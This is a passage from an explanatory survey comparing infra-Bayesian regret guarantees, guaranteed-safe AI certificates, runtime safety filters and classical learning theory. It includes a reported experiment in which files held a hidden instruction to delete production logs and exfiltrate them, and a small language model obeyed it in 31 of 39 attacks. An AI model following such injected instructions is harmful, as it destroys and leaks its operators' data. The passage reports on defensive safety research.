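In the second experiment, one option paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second option, which guarantees an average of 0.4. A Bayesian agent that was certain the first option was better could average as little as 0.3. But Aryal and colleagues gave the Bayesian agents priors that put all their weight on one corner of the possible range, and they note that an agent with a uniform prior would also have picked the second option. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't learn anything either, and would have stayed with the second option even if the first had always paid more.

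The third experiment was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor guesses whether the agent will take only a closed box or also take an open box containing $1. The closed box contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking only the closed box earns $10\alpha$ on average, while taking both earns $1 + 10(1-\alpha)$. Taking only the closed box is better when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.55, and the agent switched to doing so at that point. The agent was given the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way predictions depend on its policy, so the experiment tested whether it could calculate the best policy rather than learn it.

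The agent did have something to learn in the experiment with catastrophic losses, where caution helped in risky worlds and hurt in safe ones. In a safe world, each choice of the worse option adds 0.4 to regret on average, so the median regret of 39.6 amounts to about 99 such choices in a run of about 100. The agent almost never chose the better option because it kept treating the trap as possible. When 99% of the worlds were safe, this caution reduced the share of runs with a catastrophe from 1.5% to zero. By the experiment's own scoring, it did more harm than good, because it prevented an expected loss of about 15 (a 1.5% chance of losing 1,000) but caused a loss of about 39.

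If the class used by the algorithm from the 2025 theorem contained a law that described the safe world, low regret would require the algorithm to switch to the better option in the long run. But as with the delivery robot, fitting a severe penalty into the reward scale shrinks the gap between the options, here to 0.0004, so the bound does not rule out staying with the worse option until nearly 300 million steps have passed.

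Aryal and colleagues didn't implement that algorithm, and they measured regret against the best policy for someone who knows the true world, which is a higher benchmark than the maximin value. By that measure, their agent's regret grows in proportion to time. Their experiments show that infra-Bayesian updating works in code and that worst-case choices help when a prior is badly wrong. They provide much less evidence for the theory's main promise, which is to learn well in a world too complex to describe. In the catastrophe experiment, the agent's hypotheses included the true world. The experiment with probability ranges used a partial law, but the agent had nothing to learn.

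### A certificate estimated from logs

The most direct combination of statistical learning and verification so far is a filter for AI agents that use software tools. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) places this filter between a language model and its tools. In each situation, the filter permits certain types of tool call and blocks the rest. The paper's theorem bounds the probability that the agent does something irreversible and harmful within a fixed number of calls. Like the reactor's gate, the filter works for any AI behind it, but its credal sets come from logs instead of engineers' estimates.

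Engineers first choose a few yes-or-no facts that summarise the situation, such as whether the agent can write files and whether it is in a protected directory. The current answers to these questions form the state. The theorem then makes four assumptions:

- A1: The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the type of call, and they don't change over time.
- A2: Harm is permanent, so an agent that reaches an unsafe state never leaves it.
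- A3: The agent can always stop safely by handing control to a person.
- A4: The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever controller makes it.

The engineers must also list every state that each call could lead to. They don't need to know the probabilities, but the guarantee fails if they leave out a possible state.

For each pair of state and call, the method takes the observed frequencies of the next states and surrounds them with a credal set. The set contains every distribution on the listed states whose total absolute difference from the frequencies is at most

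$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{(2^k-2)R}{\delta}},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations used, $k$ is the number of possible next states, $R$ is the number of pairs, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that any of the sets misses the truth. The engineers must fix $n$ before they look at the logs. Otherwise the amount of data could depend on the results, for example because an agent stopped using a tool after its first failure. If a pair has fewer than $n$ observations, its credal set contains every distribution on the listed states.

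The verifier then works backwards from the last step, as it did for the reactor, and takes the worst permitted call and the worst distribution each time. Write $\bar V_T$ for the resulting bound over $T$ calls. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$ over the collection of the logs,

$$P(\text{the agent reaches an unsafe state within } T \text{ calls}) \le \bar V_T$$

for every controller behind the filter. A company can therefore replace its language model without recomputing the certificate. The engineers can also use the same logs to choose the filter and to certify it, because the credal sets don't depend on which calls the filter permits.

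The bound approaches the true worst case at a rate of about $T/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of logged episodes, provided the logs cover every pair the agent can reach. Suppose there are 100 pairs, a call has two possible results, one of them harmful, and $\delta$ is 0.05. If the harmful result never occurred in 10,000 observations, the credal set still includes probabilities of up to about 2% for it, so ten such calls have a worst-case risk of about 19%. Lowering the 2% per call to 0.1% would take about 4 million observations. Much of this data requirement comes from the general-purpose formula. An exact bound for a single event that has never occurred would give about 0.08% from the same 10,000 observations.

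Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid with a dangerous block in the middle, where they could calculate the true risk. With 12,000 logged episodes, the certified upper bound on the risk of entering the block within 16 moves was 7.2%, while the exact worst-case risk was 0.9%. In 200 further trials with fresh logs, the true risk never exceeded the certified bound. But the filter was restrictive. It blocked about half of all moves, twice as many as it would have if the method could use every observation.

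The second test used a simulated file system and logs from a competent agent that had never done anything dangerous. One filter treated the frequencies in the logs as exact. It certified zero risk because the logs contained no dangerous calls, but an adversarial controller caused harm every time. With the robust filter, which blocked 4.2% of the possible calls, the adversary caused no harm and a competent agent still finished 99% of its tasks.

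This filter also had a certified risk of zero to two decimal places. With 4,000 observations per pair, frequencies alone couldn't reduce the certified risk from a listed danger much below 3% per call. The zero must therefore come mainly from the engineers' lists, which ruled out harm from the permitted calls.

Baheri and Wei then put seven controllers behind the filter, a scripted agent and six configurations of small Qwen language models. In 30% of episodes on average, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. None of the 1,050 episodes with the filter ended in harm, compared with zero to 84.7% of episodes without it, depending on the controller. The largest model obeyed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacks without the filter, and the filter stopped all 31 without reducing the model's success rate of 55.3%. The filter raised one smaller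 model's success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%, because the blocked call made the model go back for a confirmation it had skipped.

The method avoids two weaknesses of the learners in the regret theorems. It doesn't have to cause harm to learn what to avoid, because it blocks any unfamiliar call that might lead to harm. Its bound also covers a short task from the first call, because it doesn't depend on an average converging. For guaranteed-safe AI, the method replaces hand-written probabilities with estimates with a stated confidence.

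But engineers still have to define harm, choose the facts and list the possible results, so they build most of the world model themselves. The method also doesn't guarantee useful work, because a filter that permits only stopping always passes. Its credal sets represent ignorance about fixed probabilities, whereas an infra-Bayesian law can describe an environment that keeps changing in response to the agent. If the probabilities at any pair can differ by up to $\eta$ depending on the history, the bound rises by as much as $T\eta/2$. For 10 calls and an $\eta$ of 0.02, that adds up to 10 percentage points.

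Some failures of A1 are detectable in logs. When Baheri and Wei deleted the fact recording whether the agent has confirmation, a statistical test detected a problem in four of the seven pairs it could check. They point out that such a test can only refute a choice of facts, not certify it.

### An incompleteness result

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues mathematically that no fixed verifier can certify every safe behaviour. He encodes an interaction as a string of bits containing the input, the system's output and the rule it must obey. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity.

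Hasan proves that for every sound formal system there is a limit on $n$ above which the system can't prove any statement of the form "this string obeys the rule and has a complexity above $n$". Suppose it could prove such statements for arbitrarily large $n$. A program could then search through all proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and print the string. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus about $\log n$ bits to specify $n$. For large $n$ the total is less than $n$ bits, so the string's complexity is below $n$ and the system has proved something false.

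The theorem is sound, but Hasan's conclusion about verifiers doesn't follow from it. The obstacle is proving that something is highly complex. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that no formal system can prove this beyond some limit, but a safety verifier doesn't need to. Suppose a robot must never exceed 1 metre per second, and its log contains a million unpredictable speeds. The log is very complex, yet a simple program can read every entry in this or any other log and check whether the robot obeyed the rule.

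Hasan recommends that each output come with its own proof of safety. If the conclusion followed, it would also rule out many of these proofs, because each must be valid in some formal system.

Checking other kinds of rule has limits. For example, no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program will ever send a message. But a gate doesn't need to decide every case. It can block whatever it can't prove safe, though this also blocks some safe actions.

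### The state of practice

In the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, an international group of AI safety researchers judged that strong formal assurance for frontier AI systems was not yet possible. The experiments of 2026 don't overturn that judgement. Baheri and Wei certified the calls that small models could make in a simulated file system, not the behaviour of a frontier model in the open world.

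The largest test of the guaranteed-safe approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It has run since mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields behind a verified gatekeeper, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only this way. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that frontier AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement has become less likely.

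The programme changed course as a result. It moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building open-source tools for modelling and verification. The reason given in an interview published by ARIA (2025) was that many of the capabilities were now likely to arrive soon anyway. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. A funding call that closed in July 2026 sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to attack them. Software is a sensible place to start because much of its behaviour follows from code that a verifier can read, so less depends on measurements of the outside world.

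The published results are preliminary. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test systems based on the models.

ARIA also helped fund Appel and Kosoy's research on regret bounds and Kosoy and Pathak's research. Ammann wants the programme's modelling framework to handle both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, so engineers could eventually use the same tools to write world models for a verifier and partial laws for a learner.

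## Whether any other approach offers comparable guarantees

Nobody seems to have stated that only infra-Bayesian theory offers guarantees of its kind. The closest is a forum post whose author was disappointed that only infra-Bayesian researchers were trying to build a rigorous mathematical theory of superhuman agents. The complaint was about what researchers were attempting, not what they had proved. The author doubted that infra-Bayesianism would give an answer in time and wished there were a hundred research directions like it. The post also criticised Scott Aaronson's approach to alignment, and the author retracted it after Aaronson replied.

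Kosoy thinks researchers need a theory of agents before they can be confident about which approach to alignment is most promising. Her models for such a theory are information theory and complexity theory, which explain what their central quantities are even though many conjectures remain open. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, she says that as evidence that an AI was aligned, she would want a detailed mathematical theory with assumptions that computational experiments and other sciences support. Any theory could in principle meet that standard. She also acknowledges that infra-Bayesianism's rule for updating beliefs is equivalent to one that two economists, Gilboa and Schmeidler, published in 1993.

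On the guaranteed-safe AI side, Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) is subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and its abstract calls the approach the only path that *guarantees* safe and controlled AGI. The paper distinguishes a world that merely turns out to be safe from one in which people have very good reason to expect safety. Its central argument is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. This explains why a proof would be valuable, but it doesn't show that nothing else could provide a guarantee. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect precise formal models of social systems, which are much harder to build than models of computer programs.

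Dalrymple and colleagues concede that guaranteed-safe AI may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees. They describe extracting a readable policy from a trained network and proving its safety directly, without a separate world model. They suspect that this will often be harder, because a policy can be more complicated than the world it acts in. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. But they say that whether it is harder is an empirical question.

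### Four meanings of "comparable"

Two guarantees might be comparable because both are theorems, neither needs stronger assumptions than the other, both rule out the same failures, or both apply to systems people can build. How guaranteed-safe AI compares with infra-Bayesian theory depends on which of these criteria is used.

Guaranteed-safe AI clearly has theorems, and its formal definition is broad enough to include the infra-Bayesian ones. A learning algorithm counts as a policy. The world model can let nature pick one law from a list at the start and stay within it from then on. The specification can score a policy by how close its expected average reward comes to that law's maximin value. Appel and Kosoy's proof is then a certificate for their algorithm. It might still fail the verbal definition, which requires the specification to encode the risks society accepts, because an arbitrary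 reward doesn't encode them.

The regret bound assumes only that some law on a list is true, so if the engineers' model is on the list, this assumption is weaker than the certificate's. But the regret theorem also requires rounds that start afresh and a reward that the agent can calculate. The reactor's certificate doesn't require these, so neither programme assumes strictly less than the other.

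A certificate can limit the chance of a single collision, which a regret bound doesn't do directly. It can also cover poor performance, because a specification can be a reward with an upper limit. If the hospital's table is right, a verifier can prove that a robot that always uses the busy corridor will deliver at least 90% of its parcels on average, starting with the first run. An infra-Bayesian learner approaches that level only gradually, but it can learn from experience which law to rely on, which the verifier can't do.

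Guaranteed-safe AI is ahead on use with real systems, since the filter built from logs has already worked with real language models. Appel and Kosoy set computational efficiency aside in their work on infra-Bayesian guarantees. But the need to work with real systems also counts against the more ambitious proposals for guaranteed-safe AI, such as a proof that a chatbot never gives harmful advice.

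### Guarantees from ordinary learning theory

The harder test for a claim of uniqueness comes from learning theorists who have nothing to do with Kosoy's agenda. Appel and Kosoy discuss several lines of this work:

| Approach | Guarantee | Main assumption | Limit according to Appel and Kosoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds with a misspecification term | Average regret falls to a level set by the model's error | Some model in the class is nearly right everywhere | Realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions |
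| Adversarial bandits and reinforcement learning | Reward close to that of the best fixed policy in hindsight | The environment has a simple, exact description within each round | Learning is often intractable when a round has many steps |
| Robust decision processes with a simulator | Good worst-case reward in the real world | The real world is within a set distance of the simulator | The simulator must be accurate, and the learner must be able to model it exactly |
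| Zero-sum games with hidden moves | Reward close to the game's maximin value | Finitely many states, and episodes that restart | The regret grows faster than in their own bound |

**Misspecification.** These bounds add a term to the usual regret:

$$\text{regret} \le R(T) + c\,\zeta\,T,$$

where $R(T)$ is what the bound would be if the class contained the truth, $\zeta$ is the distance from the real environment to the nearest model, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose a robot's model is off by at most 0.001 in most of a hospital but by 0.3 in one ward. With a distance that takes the largest error anywhere, $\zeta$ is 0.3, even if the robot never needs to enter that ward. A law can match the model elsewhere, with a small margin, and leave the ward open. This costs almost nothing if the best route avoids the ward.

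If the error is about the same everywhere, the two approaches are nearly equivalent. In single-step rounds, the law that permits every distribution within $\zeta$ of the model's has a maximin value at most $2\zeta$ below the best action's true average reward, so low regret on this law gives the same kind of guarantee with $c=2$. Partial laws are therefore more flexible, but the older approach gives much the same protection against small, uniform errors.

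The limit that Appel and Kosoy describe doesn't apply when there are only a few options. Exp3, an adversarial bandit algorithm whose bound also holds for the maximin value, assumes nothing about the rewards except their range, so it has low regret on every law. For a choice between two hospital routes, this guarantee is stronger than the infra-Bayesian one.

Exp3's regret bound is too weak to be useful when there are many policies. In the robust process, with about $10^{70}$ policies, the bound would take about $10^{74}$ episodes to fall to a regret of 0.1 per episode. Appel and Kosoy's bound for the same problem takes about 50 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

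**Simulators.** Most research on learning in robust decision processes uses credal sets shaped like balls, with a simulator's distribution at the centre. Suppose the simulator gives a robot on the busy corridor a 0.95 chance of a delivery and a 0.001 chance of a collision. If the real delivery rate can be as low as 0.90, the ball has to allow 0.05 of the probability to move between outcomes, so it also allows a collision rate of 0.051, about 25 times the engineers' limit of 0.002. A law can avoid this by setting separate limits for deliveries and collisions.

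A verifier can also use separate limits, so the shape of the sets isn't the main difference. In this research, the robot learns in the simulator, not in the hospital. Appel and Kosoy mention one exception where the agent learns from the real process, but each credal set there is either a single distribution or known in advance.

### Games with hidden moves

Game theory provides the clearest counterexample to the claim that only the infra-Bayesian framework offers such guarantees. Tian and colleagues proved a bound for games with hidden moves that, as Kosoy has pointed out, is also a regret bound for laws. It appeared in October 2020, two months after Kosoy and Appel began to publish their framework, and doesn't use that framework. Tian and colleagues trace the benchmark to work by Brafman and Tennenholtz in 2002.

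The agent learns while it plays, doesn't need to know how its opponents choose their moves, and can face opponents who react to its past behaviour. With ten opponents who have five moves each, there are nearly 10 million combinations of moves at each step, but neither the regret bound nor the computing time depends on that number. Earlier methods required observing the opponents' moves, and their computing time grew exponentially with the number of opponents.

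Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, made the guarantee adapt to the opponent. Measured against the worst the opponent actually did, the regret over $K$ episodes is at most of the order of

$$\min\{\sqrt{K} + (CK)^{1/3},\; \sqrt{LK}\},$$

where $C$ measures how much the opponent's policies vary and $L$ is the number of times the opponent switches policy. Over a million episodes with four switches, this is at most about 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The worst-case rate of $K^{2/3}$ would give 10,000.

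Liu and colleagues consider Appel and Kosoy's measure of regret weaker than the one used for these games, because nature moves after the agent. Rock-paper-scissors shows how much this can matter. If both players move at once, a player who chooses at random breaks even on average. If the opponent may look first, the player can lose every round. The maximin value is then a certain loss, and any way of playing achieves it. (Appel and Kosoy's general framework could represent the simultaneous game by making "choose at random" an action in its own right, but their theorem for robust processes lets nature look first.)

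The difference disappears if the opponent never changes its policy. Appel and Kosoy's class of robust processes includes every process with exact probabilities, so one of the true laws describes exactly what happens against that opponent. That law's maximin value equals what the best reply would earn. The two lines of research have therefore reached similar guarantees, though each still has something the other lacks.

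### Predicting half of a sequence

When the task is pure prediction, a classical learner can handle Kosoy's string in which only every second bit is predictable, even though no model in its class is true.

Solomonoff induction is an idealised predictor that considers every program that could have printed the sequence so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Its classic guarantee assumes that a computable probability distribution generates the sequence. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves a guarantee without this assumption. If a computable rule correctly predicts infinitely many of the bits and makes no prediction for the rest, the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the correct bit approaches 1 at the positions the rule predicts, whatever the other bits are.

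The proof considers the programs that print a wrong bit where the rule makes a prediction. Because the rule is computable, the mistake can be detected and each of these programs can be made to halt there. Programs that halt like this have a vanishing share of the total weight along any infinite sequence, so the wrong bit's share vanishes too. The result requires the predictor to rescale the probabilities of 0 and 1, which otherwise don't add up to one because some programs stop printing. Without rescaling, the predictor can fail on a pattern as simple as "each even bit repeats the bit before it".

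Lattimore and colleagues relied on an unpublished theorem for the last step and gave no rate. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, supplied one. If a program of $k$ bits can check the pattern, the squared errors add up to at most the order of

$$k^4\,2^{2k}.$$

For a 20-bit program, this bound is about $10^{17}$, up to an unknown constant. It isn't known whether the true total is much smaller. There is a far better bound, of order $k^3\log^4 k$, for learning to label inputs with a rule that runs within a fixed time limit. One example is telling black-and-white films from colour ones, where the rule may be simple even though nobody could write a simple model of which films exist.

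Appel and Kosoy's market converges much faster than Solomonoff induction when a short list of laws is enough. Suppose each round consists of two bits, and one of a million laws is "the second bit is 0". With $\delta = 0.001$, the total squared distance between the forecasts and this law is at most about 21. The squared distance in a round is at least half the probability that the forecast gives to a wrong second bit, so these probabilities add up to at most about 43, however many rounds there are. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that the corresponding total for Solomonoff induction can exceed any fixed limit, although it grows very slowly. Solomonoff induction doesn't need a list and covers every computable pattern, but as a result no computer can run it. This is an extreme case of Appel and Kosoy's objection to very large hypothesis classes.

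Patterns that involve chance are harder. If every second bit is 0 with probability 0.7, independently of everything else, nobody knows whether ordinary Solomonoff induction always learns this. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a modified predictor that can consult a hypothetical device for answers about programs, including programs that use the device themselves. Appel and Kosoy's market handles such a pattern easily if the right law is on its list.

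The larger gap is between predicting and acting. An agent that uses Solomonoff induction might keep taking a wasteful action because some program still predicts a huge reward for it later. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi says he is unsure whether such an agent would learn to stop, even in a world that its actions don't affect. He adds that the question makes sense only if the designers first remove every program that contains a trap.

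### How much of the claim survives

The best case for infra-Bayesian theory is that none of the rivals discussed here combines learning, partial hypotheses and a reactive environment as generally. Exp3 needs a small number of options. Robust agents trained in a simulator don't learn after they leave it, and Solomonoff induction doesn't choose actions. Tian and colleagues' agent combines all three, but only in games with finitely many states. Appel and Kosoy's first theorem applies to any class of laws for which someone can build a good estimator. Foster and colleagues had already built a theory of this scope for exact models, and Appel and Kosoy's achievement was to extend it to partial laws.

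The best objection is that a bound on average reward doesn't guarantee safety, however weak its assumptions. Cohen and Hutter assume realizability, and the guarantee for the filter built from logs requires fixed probabilities, but both results bound the probability that an event ever happens. Appel and Kosoy assume less about the world, but their theorem allows rare disasters and doesn't cover traps that outlast a round. The owners of a chemical reactor would reasonably prefer either of the narrower guarantees if they had good evidence for its assumptions.

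Dalrymple and colleagues say that computational learning theory, the field that regret bounds belong to, is typically concerned with "narrow performance metrics", whereas they also want specifications that provide strong safety assurances for advanced systems in open-ended environments.

This criticism is only partly fair to infra-Bayesian theory. Designers can make the performance measure as broad as they like, for example by scoring a whole episode on whether it was free of harm. The criticism is right that the theorem then bounds the average of that measure over many episodes. It is least fair about open-ended environments, because the theory uses partial laws in order to cope with a world that nobody can fully describe. Guaranteed-safe AI has the more suitable kind of specification for such a world, but nobody has yet certified an advanced system in one.
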